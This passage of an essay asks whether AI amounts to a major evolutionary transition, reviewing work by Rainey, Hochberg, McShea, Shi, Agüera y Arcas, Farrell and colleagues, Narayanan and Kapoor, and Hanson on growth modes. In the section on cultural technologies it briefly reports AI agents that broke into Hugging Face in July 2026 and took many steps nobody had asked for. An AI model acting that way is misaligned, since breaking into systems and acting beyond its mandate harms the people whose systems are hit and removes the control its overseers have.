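The biological figure is hard to interpret. If Earth's roughly 10<sup>30</sup> microbes sent all of this information, each would send one bit about every 12 days. We can learn little from the total about whether any of these signals matter. Internet traffic totals have a similar problem, because a large part of the traffic is video that people watch once.

We can't learn much about AI in particular from either comparison. Computers were storing and sending huge amounts of data before language models, so if quantity were enough, the transition would belong to digital technology in general. Most of this data isn't hereditary either, because it isn't used to build a successor to anything. AI has a better claim because engineers can copy a trained model exactly, including what it has learned, and use it to train the next one. That is a new way of passing on learned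 abilities, and it might be enough under the 1995 definition. But that definition seems rather generous, since printing also changed how people passed on information and isn't on the list.

### How two partners can come to reproduce as one

The biologist Paul Rainey has applied the stricter test of individuality to AI. Transitions in individuality can be fraternal, among relatives, as when the cells of one family formed the first animals, or egalitarian, between unlike partners, as when the archaeon joined the bacterium. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), Rainey considers it extremely unlikely that human societies will become like beehives, because people would have strong reasons to break any rule that benefited the group but left them with fewer children. That problem would go away only if one woman had all the children, like a queen bee.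 He thinks a transition between people and AI is much more likely.

Selection can act on a pair only if pairs differ, reproduce as pairs and have offspring that resemble them. This seems circular, because reproduction is complicated and one would expect selection to have produced it. Rainey answers that the surroundings can provide these conditions at first, which he calls ecological scaffolding. He imagines bacteria in a pond that need oxygen from the surface and can stay there only by clinging to reeds. Each reed gets its own mat. When a mat grows too heavy and sinks, cells from another reed may settle in its place, so the other mat has in effect had offspring. Some mats leave more descendants than others, even though the bacteria have evolved no ability to live as a group.

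His laboratory tested the idea with two strains of a bacterium that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. An equal mixture looks yellow. The researchers put mixtures into 60 small wells and let them grow for 48 hours. They then chose the 30 wells closest to yellow, discarded the rest, and used two samples of about 100 cells from each chosen well to start 60 new wells. In a second set of wells, they followed the same procedure but chose the 30 at random.

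After 35 rounds, the green cells had taken over all the randomly chosen wells because they grow slightly faster. Even a small advantage would be enough, since a green-to-red ratio that rose by 20 per cent each round would be about 590 to 1 after 35 rounds. When the researchers chose the yellow wells, however, the mixtures stayed yellow.

So an outside rule can keep two partners together even when one would otherwise displace the other. But the bacteria hadn't become one organism. Nothing tied red cells to green ones, and the green cells would presumably have displaced the red ones if the researchers had stopped selecting. Rainey expects longer selection to favour cells that keep the mixture stable themselves, for instance by sticking together. He cites a mathematical model in which offspring kept resembling their parents after the outside rule ended.

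### Inheriting a parent's AI

Rainey suggests that, for people and AI, a law could take the place of the experimenters. It would require everyone to carry an AI device and to copy its contents onto a new device for each child they had. The device couldn't reproduce by itself, but the copying would give it descendants. Families would differ in their devices as well as their genes, and those whose combination of the two worked best would tend to leave more children. He notes that parents already hand down phones with their apps and data, and that phones already affect whom people meet and how healthy they are.

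The contents might come from only one parent, just as mitochondria usually come from the mother alone, which prevents harmful competition between two sets. Rainey also worries that a government or religious group could use the copying to install algorithms that serve its own interests.

He describes the arrangement as relatively trivial, but it has to preserve the differences between families, and that could be difficult. Breeders use a simple equation for how much a population changes in one generation:

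*R* = *h*<sup>2</sup>*S*

Here *S* is how far the parents differ from the average of their generation, counting each parent once for every child. *h*<sup>2</sup> is the share of that difference that their children inherit, and *R* is the resulting change in the average. Suppose devices differ in how much they encourage large families, and the parents' devices score 5 points above average. If the children's devices keep 80 per cent of the difference, the average rises by 4 points in a generation.

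But today an assistant's behaviour comes mostly from the company's latest model. If only 10 per cent of the difference survived the updates, the average would rise by half a point in about 30 years. A single update could change every device by more than half a point overnight. The law would therefore have to control what companies changed, as well as make parents copy their data.

### Rainey and Hochberg's comparison with mitochondria

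In 2025 Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg published an opinion article in PNAS comparing people and AI with the two microbes that became the eukaryotic cell. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) explains that in the future they imagine, people would supply reproduction and energy, and AI would be the information centre. They see early signs of this in AI's influence on people's choice of partners and careers, and in how people train AI systems that then change how people behave. Hochberg says such a transformation would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because many earlier transitions also involved a loss of autonomy.

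That offers little reassurance about the part that loses its autonomy. Cells with mitochondria have been very successful, but human mitochondria have only 37 genes left. Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) says it is hard to predict how adaptive such a transition would be. It recommends studying earlier transitions so that people can cooperate with AI without giving up control of their own lives.

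The comparison is also imperfect, because both microbes were reproducing before they met. People made AI, and it is still unclear what it would mean for AI to reproduce.

### Three routes to a combined individual

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, addresses this gap by considering new individuals that begin inside an existing lineage. Most things a lineage produces, such as duplicated genes and human tools, stay under its control or remain part of its environment. But some cancers have escaped from the animals they began in. One spreads between dogs and another between Tasmanian devils when they bite each other, and both have kept evolving long after the first animal died. They show that part of an organism can start a separate population. Rainey thinks an offshoot could also rejoin its parent lineage and become part of how that lineage reproduces. He calls this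 an autogenic transition.

He describes three routes by which AI might form a combined individual with people, or come close to it.

| Route | What reproduces | New individual? | What is missing today |
|---|---|---|---|
| People depend on lasting AI systems that companies retrain and update | Only the people | No, though the systems may affect who has children | Nothing, since today's language models fit this description |
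| AI systems copy themselves, evolve and form partnerships with people | People and AI, at first separately | Yes, if they come to reproduce together | AI lineages that sustain themselves and stay with particular people |
| Children inherit AI from their parents | Each person and their AI together | Yes | A reliable way to pass on what a parent's AI has learned |

Language models change from version to version, but no person or family has a model that reproduces with them. Companies copy models and users have children independently of each other. Until these events are linked, selection cannot act on a person and an AI as a unit, however much the person uses the AI.

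A society could begin to link humans and AI by allowing people to have children only if they were connected to a particular AI system. Rainey (2026) treats this as a borderline case because the AI would affect who reproduced without having descendants of its own.

Businesses might make this transition sooner than families. They already differ and compete, but they don't usually reproduce. Rainey suggests a company might put its routines, training methods and ways of making decisions into an AI system. Someone could then copy the system to another city, where it would recruit new staff and run a similar business. If many businesses spread this way, competition would favour those that produced the most reliable copies. These businesses would tend to keep the employees who followed the system's instructions.

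A franchise already does some of this with a manual. But the restaurants in a chain don't usually found new restaurants that inherit their own improvements, so the chain is growing more than it is reproducing. A business would come closer to reproducing if an AI system carried each branch's improvements into the new branches that branch founded. This process wouldn't be tied to the slow pace of human generations, since a business could have descendants within months. Rainey credits some of his thinking here to Thore Schönfeldt, who writes in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* that it is still unclear how people and replicating AI lineages could become subject to this kind of evolution.

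Rainey doesn't expect that inventing AI would be enough to put people in charge of a combined individual. Selection would favour whatever arrangement left the most descendants, and the AI might be better placed to coordinate it. But he is describing what would have to happen, and Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) emphasises that he isn't predicting it will.

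### Hammers, and the boundaries of societies

People have evolved alongside tools for a very long time, but Rainey argues that people and AI could come to depend on each other much faster, because AI can learn from its user and respond at once. He accepts that AI still has a lot in common with a hammer. A good hammer could help its owner survive, and people improved hammers and passed them on. He even accepts that a person with a hammer could in principle meet the same conditions.

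This explains why selection might act on a person and an AI as a pair sooner than on a person and another tool, but not why learning is necessary. If a law made every child inherit an exact copy of a parent's hammer, and hammers affected how many children people had, selection could act on the person and the hammer together. The difference between AI and a hammer is therefore one of speed and degree. It may still be large in practice, since AI, unlike a hammer, can advise people on whom to marry.

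Another objection is that the people who would make up any larger individual don't fit the pattern of earlier transitions. McShea (2023) discusses human societies, with or without AI, in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*. Some researchers think societies have already made such a transition. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a proposal that tribes with their own cultures became a kind of organism more than half a million years ago. McShea gives reasons to doubt ideas like this but doesn't claim to refute them.

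He begins with boundaries, because selection needs a distinct thing to act on, with more connections inside it than to the outside. People belong to families, workplaces, clubs and countries that overlap, so none of these is very distinct. McShea compares the effect to chocolates melting together in a box. The problem is worse with AI. Someone may use three assistants in a day, and one model may serve millions of people, so it is hard to say which person and which AI would make up the individual. Rainey's law would solve this by giving each person one device, but people don't use AI that way now.

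McShea's next reason is that societies mostly grow or persist, and seldom have offspring. An aspen can beat its neighbours by spreading across a hillside, but reproduction tests many variants at once, which is why he credits it with producing complex organs and bodies. AI companies also succeed mainly by growing. This is a good argument against treating a whole society and its AI as one individual, and Rainey agrees with McShea about societies. The argument doesn't apply to a person with an inherited device, because people have children.

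The remaining two reasons concern the parts of a highly integrated individual, which usually specialise for life and tend to become simpler. A liver cell never turns into a nerve cell, whereas people can change occupations, for example from firefighter to pianist. Mitochondria became simpler when they lost most of their genes. Human brains may have shrunk a little in the past few thousand years, but McShea finds this inconclusive, and he thinks people are still physically capable of surviving alone in the wild.

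AI hasn't changed this yet. Someone who has forgotten how to read a map because of a phone can learn again, and children are born as able to learn it as before. Still, we should expect an early partnership to look like this, since the two microbes probably began with a loose association too. McShea says his evidence is mainly impressionistic and that people might become parts of a larger individual by a route unlike the earlier ones. His reasons show how far people are from being like mitochondria, but they don't rule out a move in that direction.

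### Becoming one mind

A person and an AI might also become one individual in a sense that doesn't involve reproduction. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) responds to Rainey and Hochberg by distinguishing evolutionary from cognitive individuality. An evolutionary individual is a unit that selection can act on, while a cognitive individual keeps and revises its own picture of events and uses it for many purposes. Natural selection might favour some colonies over others even if no colony had a mind, and a person and an AI could share a memory without having any descendants.

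Shi sorts human–AI relationships into five levels. At the first, people use AI as an outside tool. At the second, it helps organise their thinking, as a navigation app does. At the third, the person and the AI develop lasting habits of responding to each other. At the fourth, what they do next depends on a shared record. At the fifth, they jointly maintain memories that both can revise and use across different kinds of thinking, in line with the person's goals and values. Shi considers the second level common today, the third emerging and the fourth possible in some AI agents, but says nobody has established the fifth.

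If someone tells an assistant about a family quarrel and a year later it reminds them of a detail they had forgotten, it has only done what a diary could do. To reach the fifth level, the detail would have to change how the person remembers the quarrel, the person's later memories would have to change the assistant's record, and the person and the assistant would both have to use the result when planning the next family visit. Researchers could test for this by measuring whether people's memories change after long use of an assistant.

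However, Shi's fifth level seems to combine the question of whether integration has happened with the question of whether it is desirable. A system that stored and revised memories jointly but ignored the person's goals might still be a single mind, though a rather worrying one. Respect for the person's goals is a good reason to prefer one kind of integration over another, but it is less clear that such respect should decide whether integration has happened.

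### Agüera y Arcas's case that it has already begun

The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues in his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?* that AI is a major evolutionary transition. He regards life as a form of computation and thinks it becomes more complex mainly when simpler things merge and come to depend on each other. On this view, the merger of an archaeon and a bacterium that led to eukaryotic cells is a typical example of how evolution produces something new.

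He supports this with an experiment in which he and his colleagues filled a computer with thousands of short strings of random bytes. The computer picked two strings at random, joined them, ran them as a program that could overwrite itself, and separated them again. After millions of these encounters, strings that copied themselves took over. Nobody wrote these strings, whereas Thomas Ray had written the first program in Tierra. They appeared even when the team turned off random mutation, so Agüera y Arcas attributes them to short pieces of code that combined into longer ones.

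He argues that people and technology have been merging in a similar way. Human intelligence was already collective, since no one person knows how to run a city, and AI is a recent addition to it. People and machines already depend on each other. Most people in a large city would soon run out of food and clean water without machines, and the machines would stop if there were no people.

This is probably the best argument that AI is a major evolutionary transition, because it doesn't require AI to be alive by itself or rebuild its own chips, and it doesn't depend on a strange new law. It also explains why an AI trained on human writing seems more like an outgrowth of human culture than a rival species. And if mergers have produced complexity before, it would be odd to exclude this one just because one partner is made of silicon.

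The weak point is the step from dependence to individuality. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* discusses a similar argument by Yohay Carmel, who takes people's inability to live outside a society as one sign that the society is becoming an individual. The paper replies that people can depend on one another completely without their society being able to reproduce. A city, with its power stations and computers, doesn't produce offspring that inherit its particular features. Unlike the strings in the experiment, the combination of people and AI doesn't yet copy itself.

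Agüera y Arcas could answer that reproduction is too narrow a test and that deep dependence should be enough. That definition would differ from Rainey's, and it would make the transition hard to attribute to AI, because city dwellers depended on machines for food and water before anyone had built a language model.

### A major transition without Life 3.0

A transition in individuality doesn't require a machine that can redesign itself. The microbes that formed the eukaryotic cell didn't design anything. In Rainey's scenario, the inherited device could be an assistant that couldn't improve its own code or chips. If families reliably passed it on and it affected how many children they had, they could form a new kind of individual while remaining Life 2.0 by Tegmark's definition.

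Life 3.0 could also exist without such a transition. If a machine rebuilt its own hardware and software and made complete copies of itself, natural selection might act on the copies. But each copy would be the same kind of individual as the first, and nothing that once reproduced separately would have become part of it. The machine might pass on what it had learned in a new way, but today's models already do that without redesigning their hardware.

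AI could begin Life 3.0 and a major evolutionary transition together. AI programs might first spread independently and later be able to copy themselves only as parts of a larger system that designed its own chips. That system would be both Life 3.0 and a new individual, and it wouldn't have to include any people.

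## Whether AI continues the cultural and industrial stage

Writing, print, steam power and electricity all changed human life enormously, but people remained in Life 2.0. AI may be another such technology. If so, even very large changes could belong to the history of human culture and industry, and Tegmark's third stage would still be to come. Researchers have made two arguments for continuity, one based on what AI models are made from and the other on how long societies take to absorb a new technology.

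### Large models as cultural technologies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare AI models with print and with markets. Their argument, which appeared in the journal Science, runs roughly as follows:

1. People have always relied on what other people have found out. Writing, print and internet search help them get at it, and markets and bureaucracies condense it into a form they can use.
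2. Large models take in an enormous amount of what people have written, drawn and filmed, then summarise and rearrange it.
3. An intelligent agent can also act on a changing world, correct its beliefs about that world and choose new goals. Large models can't, and making them larger won't change this.
4. Large models are therefore a new cultural and social technology, and people who treat them as agents misunderstand them.

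Markets, for example, condense information into prices. A baker can react to a bad harvest without hearing about it, because the price of flour goes up. The price leaves out nearly everything about the harvest, but the baker can still use it. A chatbot's answer similarly condenses the work of people the user will never meet. Someone who asks for help with a cover letter draws on the writing of thousands of earlier job applicants and on the ratings workers gave the model's answers during its training.

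If this is right, AI is a way for people to learn from one another, as Life 2.0 has always done. It could still be important. Farrell and colleagues say print contributed to the Enlightenment and the French Revolution, and they think AI may have effects on that scale, though they say nobody knows yet. Two of them, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, develop the idea in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology* (2026). They describe AI as another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution" and say that the Singularity, the sudden transformation of human life that some people expect from AI, began two centuries ago.

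The argument depends mostly on the third premise. The second premise can't show that AI isn't an agent, because a child also gets nearly everything she knows from other people and is still an agent. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle have an agent's abilities, since human brains do, but in March 2025 they thought all existing systems were very far from having them. That judgement is now out of date in at least one respect. AI agents now work for hours on software and research tasks, and the ones that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 took many steps that nobody had asked for. Library catalogues, to which Farrell and colleagues compare language models, don't do this. It is much less clear whether such agents choose their own goals.

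### Discovery without a human answer to copy

A system that discovered something no person knew would be even harder to describe as a catalogue. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) explains why a model that learns only from a fixed collection of human work may be unable to do this. If such a model had been trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, whose results helped lead to quantum physics, it would have had no way to predict the outcome. Somebody or something had to do the experiment to find out.

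Programs that play games get round the limit by producing their own data. Two copies of a program play each other, so every game is new data, and each copy always has an opponent of about its own strength. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way, starting with only the rules, and became stronger than any human player. The same method doesn't work automatically with language. A model that trains carelessly on its own text tends to lose the rarer things people say, so its writing becomes narrower. There is also no simple rule for judging whether an essay is good, as there is for deciding who won a game of Go.

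Mathematics does have a checker of this kind. The program Lean checks whether each step of a proof follows from the steps before it, so a model can make thousands of attempts and keep the ones that pass. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, presented in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. One contains a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, for a special class of cases. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that results without them could contain errors.

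A Lean proof is very strong evidence, but somebody still has to check that the statement Lean accepted means the same as the one in the manuscript. The proof also doesn't show how much people helped. Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors raised this problem in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026, after Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. The prompt turned out to be thousands of lines long. Google hadn't defined what counted as human help, and it reported no check on whether the agents had copied public code, although student operating systems are easy to find online. Copying is less of a concern for the mathematics, because an open problem has no complete proof to copy. But it would be useful to know who chose the problems and how many failed attempts OpenAI threw away.

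If even a few dozen of the results are both new and correct, Farrell and colleagues could still reply that the model only rearranged human work, because its proofs use definitions and theorems that people supplied. But human mathematicians do this too, so rearranging human work would no longer distinguish AI from people. Farrell and colleagues could instead point to goals, since presumably OpenAI, not the model, wanted the theorems. That would still be a real difference between today's models and people, but a much smaller one than the difference between a library catalogue and a mathematician.

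### The limits that institutions set

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue for continuity without relying on any claim about what AI can't do. They made their case in a 2025 essay, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, and restated it in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). Its main steps are these:

1. AI benefits or harms people when someone uses it, and a new ability in a laboratory does neither.
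2. Several steps lie in between. Someone has to turn the ability into a product, people have to learn to use the product, and organisations and laws may have to change.
3. Each step takes time, and many of the causes of delay lie outside the technology, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design.
4. AI will therefore transform the economy over decades, even if its abilities improve quickly.

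A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, illustrates the steps with law firms. A company trains a better language model, another builds a legal research tool on it, and then someone has to persuade firms to use the tool. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan compares this with the electrification of factories. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when they rearranged the factory around small motors on individual machines. In the United States, this happened mostly in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations.

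Fast early growth in the number of users can hide these delays. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently needed roughly another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that spend longer reasoning about a question, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. (Both facts predate the autumn of 2025, and use has grown since.)

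*AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. A forum post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, objects that the paper allows for systems that think very much like people within a few decades, which would be strange to call normal. The objection seems fair, but it applies more to the paper's title than to its argument.

A more serious problem for their account is that some uses of AI skip the slow steps. A laboratory that uses AI to improve AI doesn't have to wait for outside customers, and agents already do a large share of that work. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt anything. Their account also relies on experience from real use. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on their essay, describes progress in that account as a loop in which research depends on what happens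 when people use the products. Self-driving cars, for example, needed many years on real roads. But a model that learns mathematics with Lean, a program that checks proofs, gets its feedback inside the data centre. A laboratory may be able to make a lot of progress without the rest of society in any subject where results can be checked reliably and automatically.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because better designs can't overcome the outside obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. But they admit in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. This fits a little awkwardly with their argument, since self-improvement shouldn't make much difference to the thesis if all the important obstacles are outside the technology.

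Even so, OpenAI's manuscripts are less of a problem for them than for Farrell and colleagues. A company can publish 722 papers in a day, but a journal may take a year to referee one, and most new theorems have no practical use for a long time, if ever. The rate at which a model proves theorems is therefore a poor guide to how fast people's lives change.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also about speed, while Tegmark defines his stages by what a living thing can redesign. Farming was just as big a change even though it took thousands of years to spread. If AI took a century to gain the ability to redesign its own body, Tegmark's date would be wrong, but his third stage could still arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor don't deny this. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted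 computers.

### Machine culture

In *Machine culture*, Levin Brinkmann and colleagues (2023) take a position between treating AI as a tool of human culture and treating it as a new kind of agent. They agree that culture is the thing to study, but think machines now take part in it. Recommendation systems influence which songs and opinions people come across, chatbots explain things people once learned from a teacher or a book, and some systems produce ideas that nobody had thought of.

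Go teachers used to discourage players from invading an opponent's corner very early in the game. AI programs did it often and won, so professionals began to do it too, in many cases before anyone could say exactly why it worked, much like the students who improved their wheels by copying. Having learned the move from machines, people now teach it to each other like any other.

This description fits AI better than comparing it to a library or a rival species. People still choose most of what survives in machine culture, by deciding which models to train and which outputs to keep. In 2024, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues judged that groups of AI agents still couldn't sustain "compounding innovation", in which each discovery creates the opportunity for the next. The break would be clearer if machines learned from one another's results and kept improving them without people choosing what survives,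 because they would then have a cumulative culture of their own.

By Tegmark's definitions, though, that would make them a second example of Life 2.0, since somebody else would still have made their hardware.

### Hanson's growth modes

One might expect a change as deep as a new stage of life to show up in economic output, as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found that three growth modes describe the series well. World output doubled about every 224,000 years under foraging and every 909 years under farming, and at his fitted rate it doubles every 6.3 years under industry. Growth was therefore about 250 times faster under farming than under foraging, and about 145 times faster under industry than under farming.

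The figure for industry, a doubling every 6.3 years, would require growth of 11.6 per cent a year, which the world economy has never reached. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson explains that output had been doubling about every 15 years over the previous century, and that his model had it slowly approaching a doubling time of six years. Growth has since slowed to about 3 per cent a year, which doubles output in 23 years.

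Hanson estimates the next mode's growth rate by assuming that the next transition will resemble earlier ones. If it multiplied the growth rate by 145, the doubling time would fall from 6.3 years to about 16 days, and if it multiplied the rate by 250, to about 9 days. He estimates when this might happen from how much world output grew during each earlier mode. Foraging and farming each multiplied output by a few hundred, or about eight doublings. World output is now somewhat over a hundred times what it was in 1800, so on this pattern industry has one or two doublings left. Hanson says only that the data "weakly" suggest a new mode within a century. He has long considered machine intelligence a likely cause, but the output figures provide no evidence for this.

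In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he gives a gentler version in which the economy doubles every month or faster. Suppose the world is producing at a rate of $100 trillion a year on 1 January. With today's growth, the rate reaches $103 trillion by the end of December. If output doubles every month, the rate is multiplied by 2<sup>12</sup>, or 4,096, and reaches about $410,000 trillion. Total production for the year would be nearly 500 times what it would have been at a constant January rate. If energy use rose in step, by the end of December the economy would need almost half of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

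Such growth could still be possible despite the energy figure, since people might pay for things that use very little energy. But extending the pattern raises a separate problem. A mode that doubled output every month and lasted eight doublings would end after eight months. The next would be some 145 times faster, doubling output about every five hours, and within two days it would be replaced by one that doubled output every couple of minutes. Physical limits would have to stop this at some point, and if the pattern must eventually break, two past transitions can't establish that it will hold one more time.

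Hanson's results have varied with his assumptions. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, from June 1998, he expected a new growth mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, an essay he dated the same month, he used a different model and put the change about 150 years away. Doubling every four years means growing 19 per cent a year, which several countries have come close to for a year or two while rebuilding or industrialising. Such growth would be astonishing for the whole world, but people would still recognise it as an economy.

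### Doubts about the early figures

Nobody recorded economic output in the Stone Age, and estimates for most of history are made by multiplying a guess about the number of people alive by a guess about how much each produced. Hanson took his series from the economist Brad De Long and revised the prehistoric population figures. He admits that the data on foraging and early farming are poor.

The researcher Ben Garfinkel doubts that much can be concluded from the early figures. In the discussion of his 2020 paper *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, he calls Hanson's three modes the neatest alternative to continuous acceleration, but thinks growth before modern times was most likely irregular, with a rough upper limit. He suspects that population changes before farming mostly reflected human evolution and climate. He also gathered radiocarbon evidence suggesting that farming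 brought separate accelerations in different regions, so a single farming mode may be an average over several histories.

At the farming rate, output takes 909 years to double, so if the figure for AD 1 is wrong by a factor of two, the error is as large as nine centuries of growth.

The same figures also permit a reading with no breaks. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post, lists how long successive doublings of world output took. The first, which ended in the year 1000, took about a thousand years. The next took about 600, then 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15, the last of them ending in 1975. This looks more like steady acceleration than like two sudden jumps. Economists can describe it with the equation

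*g* = *s* × *Y*<sup>*B*</sup>

where *g* is the growth rate, *Y* is output and *s* is a constant. If *B* is zero, growth stays at the same rate whatever the level of output, as it does within one of Hanson's modes. If *B* is above zero, a larger economy grows faster, perhaps because more people have more ideas. One contributor to the discussion of Garfinkel's paper estimates *B* at about 0.55 since 10,000 BC, which would make growth nearly one and a half times as fast each time output doubled.

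On that account, farming and industry are parts of one curve, and history offers no earlier breaks to compare AI with. But the curve fits the data imperfectly. When the contributor fitted the model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a one in ten chance of output as high as the actual figure for 1820, so something unusual may have happened with industrialisation. Doubling times have also lengthened since 1975, and AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth in the last half-century has lagged far behind the long-run trend. Anyone who expects a break therefore has one well-measured example, the Industrial Revolution, and no reliable pattern.

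### Adoption and output so far

Current figures show no sign of a new growth mode. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who judged in the spring of 2026 that US growth had been average and unemployment was below 5 per cent. Thompson adds that employment and wages are still rising even in some jobs that had recently looked vulnerable, such as radiology. US output per hour has grown by about 2 per cent a year on average since the 1940s. If AI raised that to 3 per cent permanently, output per hour would double in 23 years instead of 35. This would make people much richer, but it would speed up growth by a factor of 1.5, which is far less than a factor of 145.

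In a US Census Bureau survey, the share of firms that said they use AI rose steadily from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (2026), by the economist Alex Tabarrok, both discuss the survey. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50 per cent in early 2031. A firm counts as a user whether it has rebuilt its business around AI or only uses a chatbot to edit letters.

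Software should be one of the first industries to show an effect, because programmers took up AI early. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads didn't rise correspondingly. If coding went 2.8 times faster and releases 1.3 times faster, Amdahl's law would imply that writing code was only a little over a third of the work behind a release. The rest includes deciding what to build, testing it and agreeing that it is ready. This calculation is crude, since 180 per cent is the top of a range and more activity isn't the same as more speed. But Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the finding, and the downloads may be the most informative part, because people have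 only so much use for new software.

### Why slow growth proves little

A fast-growing part of the economy can have little effect on total growth until it is large. Suppose that fully automated production makes up 0.1 per cent of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3 per cent. Total growth is 3.1 per cent in the first year, 3.2 in the second, 3.4 in the third and 3.7 in the fourth. Statistical offices often revise their growth figures by more than these differences, so an economist could easily miss the change. But growth reaches 12 per cent in the eighth year and 30 per cent in the tenth. By the end of the tenth year, automated production makes up more than two-fifths of the economy.

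Something like this happened in Britain, where iron production rose from 68,000 tons in 1788 to 1.6 million tons in 1845 (Turney, 2018, *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*). Production grew by about 5.7 per cent a year for 57 years, while the economy as a whole grew much more slowly. Someone who looked only at national output in 1790 would have had little reason to expect an industrial age.

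The example with automated production assumes, however, that such production can keep doubling whatever happens elsewhere. Hanson's paper suggests that this depends on whether the faster activity replaces the slower one or still needs it. He found that farming substituted for hunting, since a village with enough grain could do without game, so farming could take over. Industry complemented farming, because factory workers still had to eat, which made the change more gradual. If automated production could supply its own chips, power, repairs and customers, it might take over as farming did. If it needs people for any of these, slow growth in what people do will hold it back, and Narayanan and Kapoor's obstacles will matter for a long time.

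Weak growth today therefore counts against a break that has already happened, but hardly at all against one ten years from now. A more informative test would be whether some part of the economy can expand without more human work. Data centre construction does not yet meet that test, since the companies doing it are hiring electricians as fast as they can find them.

### Seven transitions within Life 2.0

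Another question is whether a break in growth would show that a new stage had begun. Turney lists seven major transitions in human culture, taken from the sociologists Patrick Nolan and Gerhard Lenski. Each is a change in the main technology a society uses to make its living. The last column of the table compares these transitions with Hanson's modes.

| Transition | Approximate date | New growth mode? |
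|---|---|---|
| Domestication of plants | 10,000 to 8000 BC | Yes, farming |
| Domestication of animals | About the same time | Part of farming |
| Copper and bronze tools | 4000 BC | No |
| The plough | 3000 BC | No |
| Iron tools | 1200 BC | No |
| Fossil fuels | AD 1800 | Yes, industry |
| Information technology | Late twentieth century | No |

All seven transitions fall within Life 2.0. A worker in a Manchester cotton mill had the same kind of body as a forager and, like the forager, had learned nearly all of her behaviour. Even the two transitions that multiplied the growth rate a hundredfold or more did not change this. If AI's effects turned out to be as large as those of industrialisation, it might be simplest to describe AI as an eighth transition, or as the second half of the seventh.

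Tegmark dates Life 2.0 to about 100,000 years ago, in the middle of Hanson's foraging mode, where the fitted curve shows no transition. Growth therefore seems a poor way to detect stages of life, since the one boundary in Tegmark's scheme that humans are supposed to have crossed had no visible effect on output. This is probably because there were still only a few hundred thousand foragers, even if they had better ideas.

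Humans have also long redesigned bodies other than their own. Farmers bred wild grasses into wheat and wild cattle into dairy cows, and engineers later designed machines. So an economy that grew by 20 per cent a year might be strange to live in, but it would still be Life 2.0 if people designed all the chips.

Each of Turney's transitions produced larger societies with more specialised occupations, a trend that might not continue with AI. He thinks specialisation held these societies together because specialists depend on one another, as a bead maker depends on a butcher. If AI systems could do the work of most specialists, people might need one another less than at any time since they began to farm. That would break with ten thousand years of cultural history, but it would not bring any machine closer to redesigning itself.

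Turney treats language separately from the seven, as a "super transition", because it linked biological evolution to cultural evolution. Young chimpanzees learn to fish for ants with sticks by watching adults, but imitation can pass on only a limited range of things, while language can pass on almost anything. For AI to be a transition like language rather than like the steam engine, it would need to change how learned abilities pass from one generation to the next. The best candidate so far for such a change is the exact copying of trained models, which by itself would barely show up in the growth figures.
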